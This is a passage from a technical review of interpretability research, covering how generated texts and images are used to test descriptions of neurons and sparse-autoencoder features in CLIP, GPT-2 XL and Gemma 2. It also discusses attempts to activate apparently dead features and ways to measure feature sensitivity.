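Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using attacks like this to evaluate interpretability methods, because a better understanding of a model should lead to better attacks. The comparison between columns supports this idea to some extent. The language model, image generator and classifier were the same throughout, so the differences must come mainly from the choice of words. The random-neuron baseline shows that adding arbitrary objects to a picture is rarely enough. The similar-words baseline is more informative, because anyone could compile that list from CLIP's text encoder alone.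 The neurons evidently provided information about the image encoder that the class names did not.

The absolute rate is much harder to interpret. A 5% success rate doesn't mean that 5% of the descriptions are right, because other failures could lower the rate even if every description were correct. The language model may leave out a word, or the image generator may leave out an object. Even when the object is there, one neuron's activity may prevent another from activating, which the team mentions as a possible problem for birds and frogs.

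A successful picture doesn't confirm the description of any particular neuron. Each word's score is summed over the lists of 100 neurons, which amounts to splitting a single combined vector, Σₙ (v·rₙ) rₙ, into texts. Errors in some lists could therefore cancel out. Each picture's description then uses as many of the 25 chosen words as possible, so it's unclear which of them mattered. In heatmaps of some pictures, the added objects contributed most to the wrong prediction and the true object least, but the heatmaps don't show which neurons were responsible.

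Gandelsman and colleagues also don't report the neurons' activations on the generated pictures, so their results don't show that the pictures activated the neurons. Gupta and Kumar (2025) measured activations in a different image model, ResNet-50, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They found that swapping in image patches that matched one of a neuron's meanings raised its activation more than swapping in random patches.

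Ordinary associations, like the one between noodles and woks, or writing in the image could also explain a wrong prediction without a neuron that has unrelated meanings. The filter removed synonyms of "deer", for example, but not necessarily things that often appear with deer, such as forests. The similar-words baseline probably includes some of these associations, but the image encoder may have learned others. The prompt also allowed signs with words on them, so some pictures may have worked in the same way as the word "pizza" on the chihuahua.

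As with the edited photographs, a direct test would be to remove the neurons' contribution. Here that means subtracting the second-order effects of the 100 chosen neurons from a misclassified picture's vector, reclassifying the picture, and comparing the result with that of subtracting the effects of 100 other neurons. Clamping a single neuron would be less informative in CLIP, because other neurons can compensate for it.

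### Follow-ups with sparse visual features

Researchers have since tried to avoid polysemantic units. *DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron into subunits that each respond mainly to one concept and whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's activation. Most other work on this problem uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) produced images from SAE features without using words. They encoded a photograph, raised or lowered the activation of one feature, and used a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For one feature, the top examples suggested pale tail feathers but also fitted birds in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which showed that it represented pale tail feathers. Features of the whole image changed in the intended direction 87.0% of the time, but features of individual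 patches did so only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Even pictures made directly from a feature's own direction can fail to change that feature as intended, so it is risky to assume that a picture made from a caption will activate the intended neuron.

To describe features, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave an image-describing model a blank white image, added one feature's direction to its image encoder and asked what it saw. Like the word lists of Gandelsman and colleagues, the answer reflects what the feature contributes to the output. For one feature, the description based on top examples (the images that activate the feature most) mentioned a bird on a branch among blossoms, whereas the one from steering mentioned dense branches with dark berries and no bird. When the team scored the descriptions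 with generated images, steering alone did worse than top examples, and combining the two did best.

Some of CLIP's mistakes come from the class names rather than the image encoder. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that contributed unusually strongly to a wrong class and found over 220 failure cases. Some involved written words or misleading backgrounds, and others involved ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. An image of the wrong kind of crane can therefore score highly even if no image neuron has two meanings.

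Dreyer and colleagues also followed one feature from input to output. They had trained a classifier on the activations of a CLIP model for skin images, in which a feature for reddish colouring counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier while adding random amounts of the feature's direction to the activations, to make it less useful as a cue. Adding red reduced the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points, which is good evidence that the original classifier had relied on that direction.

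## Testing neuron descriptions with generated text and images

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the word lists of 100 neurons together. A simpler experiment tests one description at a time. A language model or an image generator makes inputs from the description, and researchers compare how strongly the feature activates on these inputs and on control inputs that don't fit the description.

### Matching and control inputs

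Suppose a neuron's description is "days of the week". A language model writes ten sentences that each mention a day, and a researcher adds ten control sentences that don't. The table gives made-up values for the neuron's highest activation in each sentence. The neuron counts as active when this value is above 10.

| Sentences | Activations | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 30, 28, 26, 24, 20, 18, 16, 5, 4, 2 | 7 of 10 |
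| Control | 22, 12, 9, 8, 7, 6, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2 of 10 |

The description is too broad because three of the ten sentences that match it don't activate the neuron, which lowers precision to 7/10, or 0.70. It is also too narrow because two control sentences do activate the neuron, which lowers recall to 7/9, or 0.78. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.70 × 0.78 / (0.70 + 0.78) = 0.74.

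Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the number of controls. With 1,000 control sentences, a fifth of them active as before, recall would be 7/207, or 0.03. A more meaningful figure requires sampling real inputs that activate the neuron and counting how many fit the description.

Two other scores need no threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs of one matching and one control input in which the matching input has the higher activation. In the example this is 77 of 100 pairs, or 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures the size of the gap in units of the controls' standard deviation:

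MAD = (mean of matching − mean of control) / (standard deviation of control)

Here that is (17.3 − 7.2) / 6.3, or about 1.6.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, somewhat more than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

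To test whether a description was too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence using each one. To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the description. They counted the neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, meaning that about a third of the generated phrases did not activate the neuron and the description missed half of the words that activated it. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions contained information about their neurons. Recall would probably have been higher with a stricter threshold, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from only the strongest activations.

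The errors often suggested a better description. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also activated on names like "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly when the team replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "major" for "minor". Among 100 descriptions that were too narrow, the team found at least six that left out opposites. More often, the words a description missed were unrelated to it but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

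All of these descriptions had scored well in the original evaluation, and Huang and colleagues explain how that could happen. The evaluation used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. By contrast, when a language model writes examples from the description, about half will mention 2001.

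The team also tested whether the neurons affect the output as their descriptions suggest, using sentences that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is". They recorded the activations of neurons with location descriptions on this sentence, then inserted those activations while the model read the same sentence about another country. If the neurons encode the country, the model should answer "Ottawa". The team did this for several concepts, which together covered about 80,000 of the descriptions, and gradually increased the share of neurons whose activations they replaced.

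On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random ones; the exception was numbers, where they had more. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect on every task, so the method could detect neurons that mattered. Even then, the team had to replace hundreds of neurons at once and found no task where a single neuron was enough. The intervention results are therefore good evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence about what activates any one neuron.

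### Generated pictures for image neurons

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) built a similar test for image models in *CoSy*. For each description, they generated 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, using a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. As controls they used photographs from the validation set of the dataset the model was trained on. They averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in a picture and computed the AUC and MAD.

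They first tried the test on neurons whose correct description they knew. Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, so its correct description is the class name. For 50 such neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to zero for random ones.

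They then compared three ways of describing neurons in the second-to-last layer, where the correct descriptions are unknown. MILAN uses a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare the neuron's most activating images with a long list of words. INVERT picks the dataset label that best separates images with high activations from the rest. The table gives averages over 50 random neurons per model, with the AUC first and the MAD second. The last row averages the six models.

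| Model (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
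| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |
| Average | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 3.49 | 0.88 / 3.00 |

MILAN scored lowest on all six models, often close to chance. INVERT had the highest or joint highest AUC on five of the models, while CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD on five. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT picks its labels by maximizing an AUC, which may give it an advantage on that measure. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, a fourth method, FALCON, was also close to chance, and all the methods tended to score lower in earlier layers.

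Unlike the test on GPT-2 XL, *CoSy* doesn't measure recall separately, so a description that is too narrow can score very well. For example, if the pets neuron is described as "dog", the cats among the controls also activate it, but they make up too small a share of the photographs to lower the AUC much.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng measured this problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took correct labels for which inputs contain a concept, deleted half of them at random and checked whether each score fell. The kind of AUC used in *CoSy* fell for only 53% of neurons and MAD for 60%, compared with 94% for intersection over union. They recommend using generated inputs to measure precision and real inputs to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did. A second model could also label every input, including the controls, instead of the test assuming that no control fits the description.

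### Newer descriptions and SAE features

The 2023 and 2024 results apply to particular description methods, and researchers have since tested newer ones. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of 1,000 random neurons and 1,000 random SAE features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts from each description, and the controls were random texts from a natural dataset. The "clarity" score, |2 × AUC − 1|, measures how well a feature's activations separate the generated texts from the controls, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Because of the absolute value, a feature that is consistently less active on the generated texts also scores well.

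Puri and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge which natural texts fit each description. "Responsiveness" measures how well the feature's activations separate texts that fit from those that don't, and "purity" is lower when unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly.

| Features | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | the team's own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
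| SAE, 16,000 features | the team's own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | the team's own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

SAE features had lower clarity than neurons, although their higher purity suggests that they respond to fewer unrelated things. The team attributes the lower clarity to SAE features being so specific that texts generated from a slightly vague description fail to activate them. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Sentences about belts mostly fail to activate it, even though the natural texts that activate it contain the word.

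Using a better model to write the descriptions raised average clarity on the same SAE features, from 0.39 with the small model Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o. These numbers can't be used to tell whether descriptions have improved since the GPT-2 XL study, because the models and the scores are different.

The choice of controls also varies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the matching texts with neutral texts that a language model also writes, as do He and colleagues. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also test the feature's effect on the output. Puri and colleagues avoided generated controls because asking a language model to leave out a concept might bias what it writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for descriptions, adopts Puri and colleagues' clarity score and its natural controls.

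The newest methods for images use generated pictures to choose a neuron's description as well as to test it. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes descriptions one after another, guided by how strongly pictures generated from the earlier ones activated the neuron. LINE's average AUC over six combinations of model and training data was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT.

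That comparison favours *LINE*, which used the same image generator to find its descriptions. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for the search but kept the original one for the test, *LINE*'s scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. *LINE* also came first overall in a test that used only real images and correlated activations with how well each image fit the description.

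Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated pictures to reject descriptions. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards activated the neuron 26% of the time and pictures of the coat 98% of the time, so only the second description was kept. On ResNet-50, pictures made from the kept descriptions activated their neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of that gap may come from the selection itself, since the method is evaluated on the same measure it uses to choose descriptions.

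A description can beat the controls even if many other descriptions would do better. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore rescales the neuron's average response to a label so that the label in the list with the weakest response scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1.

### What can cause a failed test

The main objection to these tests is that researchers can't tell from a low score what went wrong. The description may be false. The generator may have misread a true description or been unable to produce inputs that match it. Or the feature may have no function that a short description could capture.

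Problems with the generator are common enough to matter. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", and it is unclear what a picture of any of these should show. Descriptions of text can also be unclear. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions, and ask whether "pizza and related food items" means the ingredients of pizza, Italian food in general or both.

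The most direct check is to look at the generated inputs. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and judged over 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it reads tokens rather than letters, so the team checked those cases with a program. They also removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences before scoring, so a bad generator is unlikely to have caused the low precision. However, the person checking and the generator could still have misread the description in the same way, and the check doesn't show whether the feature can be described at all.

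The tests on output neurons in *CoSy* show that the generator and the scoring work for ordinary object names. *CoSy* also repeated the image generation with ten random seeds for six classes and got almost the same AUC each time, so those scores are unlikely to be due to an unlucky batch of images. Neither result shows that the method works for abstract descriptions, or for the textures and simple shapes that neurons in early layers detect. *CoSy* argues that a description should be understandable to people, so one that can't be turned into a picture is partly at fault. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to design an activating input, though it is less fair to a description that is accurate but hard to draw.

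Testing a description on natural inputs avoids relying on a generator. If real texts that fit the description activate the feature but generated ones don't, the problem lies in the generated texts, or in a description too vague to guide them, as with "belt". If the real texts don't activate it either, the generator can't be the only cause of the failure. A language model must still decide which real texts fit the description, and the dataset must contain enough of them.

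For images, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the described object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero, which is strong evidence that those neurons depended on the object. If a neuron's activation stayed high, the result would be harder to interpret, because the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts.

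It is hardest to show that a description failed because the feature has no clear function. Ji and colleagues try to exclude neurons without a clear function in advance by dividing the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median. A low ratio means that even the neuron's strongest responses barely stand out, so there may be little to describe. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a clear function, since the strongest responses could still be to unrelated things. If a second description passes the test after the first one fails, the feature was describable and the first description was wrong. If every description fails, the right one may be missing from the list. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that a score obtained through a description measures the feature only indirectly, which is one reason to use tests that need no description.

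## Activating "dead" features from the words they promote

Most of the language-model descriptions tested so far came from a feature's top dataset examples. That method can't describe a dead feature, which is one that no input in the searched dataset has activated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead described features by the words they promote in the output. They then used those words to write prompts for features that had seemed dead, and activated several hundred of them.

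### Reading a description from the output side

The simpler of their two methods, vocabulary projection, needs only the model's weights. A language model ends its computation by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. To get the logits, the model multiplies its final internal state by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of numbers per token. Vocabulary projection puts a feature's direction d in the place of that final state:

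logits = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies just before W_U. For an SAE feature, d is the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the model's activations.

Ignoring the rescaling, suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and the row for "war" is (2, 1). The score for "war" is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A row of (0.5, 0.5) for "table" gives 0.7, and a row of (1, −2) for "holiday" gives −1.0, so this feature promotes "war" and suppresses "holiday". For each real feature, the team took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and had GPT-4o mini summarise them in a sentence.

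This calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output, and those layers might alter or cancel what the feature adds. In the second method, which includes them, the team ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature clamped to a chosen value, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions. GPT-4o mini then wrote a description from the tokens whose logits changed most.

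Vocabulary projection also takes much less computation than searching a dataset for top examples. The team estimates that describing every neuron in Google's Gemma 2 2B this way takes about 140 times less computation, even when the dataset is fairly small.

The words a feature promotes can suggest inputs quite different from those that activate it. For example, someone who knew only that the business-competition feature promotes the idea of war might write about soldiers and battles, which may well leave the feature inactive.

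To see how often this happens, the team compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both input and output tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

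Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, provide independent evidence that vocabulary projection can identify words that a feature affects. They picked out features whose ten highest-scoring tokens were closely related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They set each feature to zero on a text that strongly activated it and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing an unrelated feature of similar size changed the same token's logit by only 0.02 to 0.13.

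This result applies only to features with a coherent list of words. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models met Liu and Deng's criteria, though the share ranged from a tenth to a half depending on the cut-offs. Every direction has some highest-scoring tokens, even if they have nothing in common, and a language model asked to find a theme in them will probably suggest one.

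### Paired tests of the input and output sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs in the same way, whichever method produced them. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five neutral ones. The team took the feature's highest activation in each sentence and averaged these values within each group. A description passed if the average was higher for the sentences meant to activate the feature.

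That standard is lenient because one strong activation can meet it. If a feature's activations were 30, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the matching sentences and 5 on each of the five neutral ones, the matching sentences would have the higher average, 6 against 5, even though four of them did not activate the feature. Precision and recall, which Huang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL, would both have revealed the problem.

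For the output test, the team gave the model three openings, such as "I think", and let it continue each for up to 25 tokens with the feature clamped. They used four clamping values, two positive and two negative, chosen so that each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount. This gave 12 short texts. They made two more sets the same way, by clamping two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

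One description in this test was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". All six texts with positive clamping mentioned an epidemic or a crisis, including an "invasion of worms" in a barn. The six with negative clamping were about films, software and other unrelated subjects, so those six gave the judge little useful information. Stronger clamping didn't solve this, because it could reduce the text to one repeated word. The judge also did better than three graduate students on 100 features.

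The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from SAEs trained on the residual stream, the internal state that each layer reads and adds to. "MLP" features come from SAEs trained on what a layer's neurons add to that state. The last column covers ordinary neurons.

| Description from | Gemma 2 2B, residual | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, residual | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
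|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top dataset examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Clamping | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, data combined | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

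The input scores aren't comparable across columns. Most SAE features have an activation of exactly zero on most texts, and a tie between two averages of zero counts as a failure, so even 18.2% may be well above what a random description would get. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so a useless description of a neuron should pass about half the time.

Within each column, top dataset examples gave better input descriptions than either output method. The gap between top examples and vocabulary projection was smallest for Gemma's residual features (6.5 percentage points) and largest for its MLP features (29.5 points). The words a feature promotes are therefore a reasonable guide to what activates it in some parts of a model but a poor guide in others.

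The results on the output test are more mixed than the team's summary, which has the output methods ahead for all models. On Llama's residual features, vocabulary projection did worse than top examples, and clamping did about equally well. Across seven groups of features, three of them from the paper's appendix, vocabulary projection did better than top examples in four. Descriptions based on top examples passed only 35.1% of the time for Gemma's MLP features, barely more than chance. The team suggests that MLP layers change the model's internal state gradually, which may make their features harder to steer.

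The clearest result is that combining the methods helps. With the data from all three, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Gemma's residual features that passed the input test 10 percentage points more often than descriptions from top examples alone, and the output test almost 16 points more often. Giving it the combined data generally worked better for the input test than joining the three finished descriptions, but joining them worked better for the output test. One possible reason is that a long description gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence containing an activating word, while a short one is easier for the judge to match to a text.

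### Why a feature can seem dead

Dead features made up as much as 29% of some of the Gemma 2 SAEs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined. They took the classification from Neuronpedia, which they say used a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. Language models are trained on far more text than this. A feature that activates on average once in ten million tokens has about a 73% chance of never activating in such a sample, so it would probably be classified as dead even though the right text would activate it.

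Other features may be inactive on every possible text. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how this can happen before training has even begun. They split the quantity that determines whether a feature activates into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the model's activations x over many inputs. Suppose one coordinate of x is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a feature's weight on that coordinate is −0.01, the coordinate adds about −10 to the feature's pre-activation on every input, and the other coordinates can't offset it. Training doesn't easily fix this, because the encoder weights of a feature that never activates get no gradient.

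The severity of the problem depends on the model. With the same SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features in GPT-2, but about 72% of features were dead in AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model. They trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, so this cause may matter less for text. But they mainly used a different type of SAE from the Gemma ones, and the Gemma features could also have become inactive later in training.

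### 1,600 prompts for each dead feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead SAE features from Gemma 2 2B to find out whether Neuronpedia had missed texts that would activate them. The sample was spread evenly over the layers and over MLP and residual features. The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public Google DeepMind collection that covers every layer of the model.

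For each feature, the team first wrote descriptions using vocabulary projection and clamping, neither of which requires an activating input. Gemini then wrote 150 sentences that were likely to activate the feature according to those descriptions. The team made another 1,450 prompts directly from the lists of tokens that the two methods produced. Each of these prompts was a special token that marks the start of a text, followed by a random combination of one or more tokens from the lists.

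| Tokens after the start token | Prompts per feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | one for each token on the lists |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 250 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 12 | 200 |
| 25 | 100 |
| 32 | 50 |

The combinations of two or more tokens add up to 1,050, which leaves about 400 one-token prompts per feature. The lists included both tokens the feature promotes and tokens it suppresses, since either might be related to what activates it. The team counted a feature as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it.

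The paper reports that the prompts activated 85 MLP features (9.1%) and 491 residual features (62%). These percentages don't fit a sample of 1,850 split equally between the two types, and the appendix on the experiment doesn't give the number of each.

| Type | Activated | Reported share | Number of features this implies | Share if there were 925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 85 | 9.1% | about 934 | 9.2% |
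| Residual | 491 | 62% | about 792 | 53% |

The implied numbers add up to roughly 1,726, more than 100 short of the stated total. Perhaps the team left some residual features out of the calculation, but the paper doesn't mention this. This doesn't affect the main comparison, because 53% is still nearly six times the share for MLP features. The prompts activated 576 of all 1,850 features, or 31%.

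Of the 576 features that were successfully activated, 423 (73%) activated on the shortest prompts, which were the start token followed by a single token. Only 70 activated on one of Gemini's sentences, which is 12% of the successes and less than 4% of the full sample. If these two groups don't overlap, the other 83 needed a longer string of random tokens.

The team's example of a success is a residual feature in layer 23. The tokens it promotes all concern games and players, and its description was "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The prompt that activated it was a short line headed "Player Agency", about choices, consequences and branching narratives. When the team clamped the feature, the model wrote about game tutorials, updates to a game, a night of bowling and the football game FIFA 22. The input and the output both fit the description.

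### Whether one activating word reveals a feature's meaning

The experiment does show that at least 576 of these features weren't permanently dead, because a single activation on any prompt is enough to show that. The activations also can't have been arbitrarily small, because *Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature stays at zero until its input exceeds its own learned threshold.

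Finding out what a feature means is harder, and the team reports no control prompts. With 1,600 attempts per feature, unrelated prompts might sometimes succeed by luck. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success, about 55% of features would activate at least once. The real chance could be far lower, but nobody can tell without a control. A simple control would test each feature on the 1,600 prompts made for a different dead feature. If far fewer features activated, the words must have carried information about the individual feature.

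Even if the control succeeded, a promoted word might activate the feature simply because the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. Gemma 2 does this, while many models convert input tokens into vectors with one matrix, the embedding matrix, and compute the output logits with a different one. In the earlier example, the vector for "war" was (2, 1) and the feature's decoder direction was (0.6, 0.8), which gave "war" a high output score. If the feature's encoder vector is also (0.6, 0.8), with a bias of −1, then the input "war" gives 1.2 + 0.8 − 1, an activation of 1.0. The word that the feature promotes also activates it because both calculations multiply the same numbers.

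In a real model, the layers before the feature change the word's vector, so the match is less exact. But when only a start token precedes the word, those layers have little context to add. The encoder and decoder vectors also have to be similar, and in *Gemma Scope* they often are. Liu and Deng measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, in the larger Gemma 2 9B. It averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones.

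The encoder and decoder vectors of dead features may match even more closely. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the *Gemma Scope* SAEs began training with tied encoder and decoder vectors, and their training had no separate term for reviving dead features. A feature that was inactive from the start would therefore have kept its matching, essentially random directions. Vocabulary projection would find whichever word happened to lie closest to them, and a prompt with that word might activate the feature. The feature would then respond to the word without the model having learned anything about the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report when their features became inactive, so it's unclear how many this might apply to.

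The large difference between residual and MLP features fits this explanation. The residual stream still contains much of the word's own vector, whereas the output of an MLP layer contains only what that layer adds. A promoted word should then activate residual features much more easily, as it did. But the difference could also arise if a larger share of the MLP features were permanently dead.

Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B would help separate these possibilities, because it uses different vectors for input and output. Liu and Deng found that its early SAE features mainly recognise input tokens, while later ones mainly promote output tokens. They also found that the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features were less similar than Gemma's. If promoted words still activated many dead residual features in Llama, shared vectors could not be the whole explanation.

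Whether the description is believable also depends on how common the activating word is. A common word such as "game" should appear many times in Neuronpedia's sample of 3.2 million tokens of ordinary text. If a feature was inactive every time but activates when "game" directly follows the start token, "games" is a bad description of it, and the unusual position is probably part of the cause. A rare name or technical term may not appear in the sample, so a description based on one is more believable. The paper doesn't list the words that worked, but anyone with the prompts could count how often each one occurs in the sample.

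Gemini's sentences are better evidence because they resemble the text a model normally processes. But activating a feature once in 150 attempts is a much weaker result than passing the team's own input test, in which matching sentences must activate the feature more strongly, on average, than neutral ones. The team doesn't report how many of the revived features would pass that test.

They report that revived features are often easy to interpret and that their descriptions do well on the output test, but they give no number. Because that test clamps the feature and doesn't need an activating input, a description can pass it without helping to identify what activates the feature. Such a description may be good enough for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish "output features", which have an understandable effect, from "input features", which mainly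 capture patterns in the input. Someone designing a prompt also needs the feature to activate on ordinary text, and activation on a start token followed by one word is weak evidence that it will.

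## How reliably similar texts activate the same feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted a dead feature as revived if at least one of 1,600 prompts activated it. Someone designing an input also needs to know how often a suitable text will activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this for SAE features. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

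### What activating examples leave out

A feature's top dataset examples don't show how reliably similar texts activate it, because they never include texts on which it is inactive. If the top examples are all harmful requests, "harmful requests" looks like a good description whether the feature activates on every harmful request or only a tenth of them.

In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked for texts that were relevant to a feature's concept but did not activate the feature. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for relevance to concepts that Templeton and colleagues had matched with features. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the snippets to test. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the snippets Claude rated highly relevant. For example, the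 brain-science feature did not activate anywhere in a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres.

One possible reason is that the descriptions were too loose. Turner and colleagues found another feature that activated near the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature did not, so several features may share a broad topic. A description can also be wrong. For example, He and colleagues found that a feature described as "third-person singular verbs" responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

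### Generating texts from examples

To avoid blaming a feature for a bad description, Tian and colleagues show the text generator examples instead. For each feature, they search 2 million tokens of text and cut out a short snippet around each activation, with ten tokens before the activating token and ten after. They keep 15 snippets, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones. They mark the activating tokens and ask GPT-4.1-mini for new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary only in the ways the snippets do. Finally, they run the language model and the SAE on ten new texts:

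sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (all new texts)

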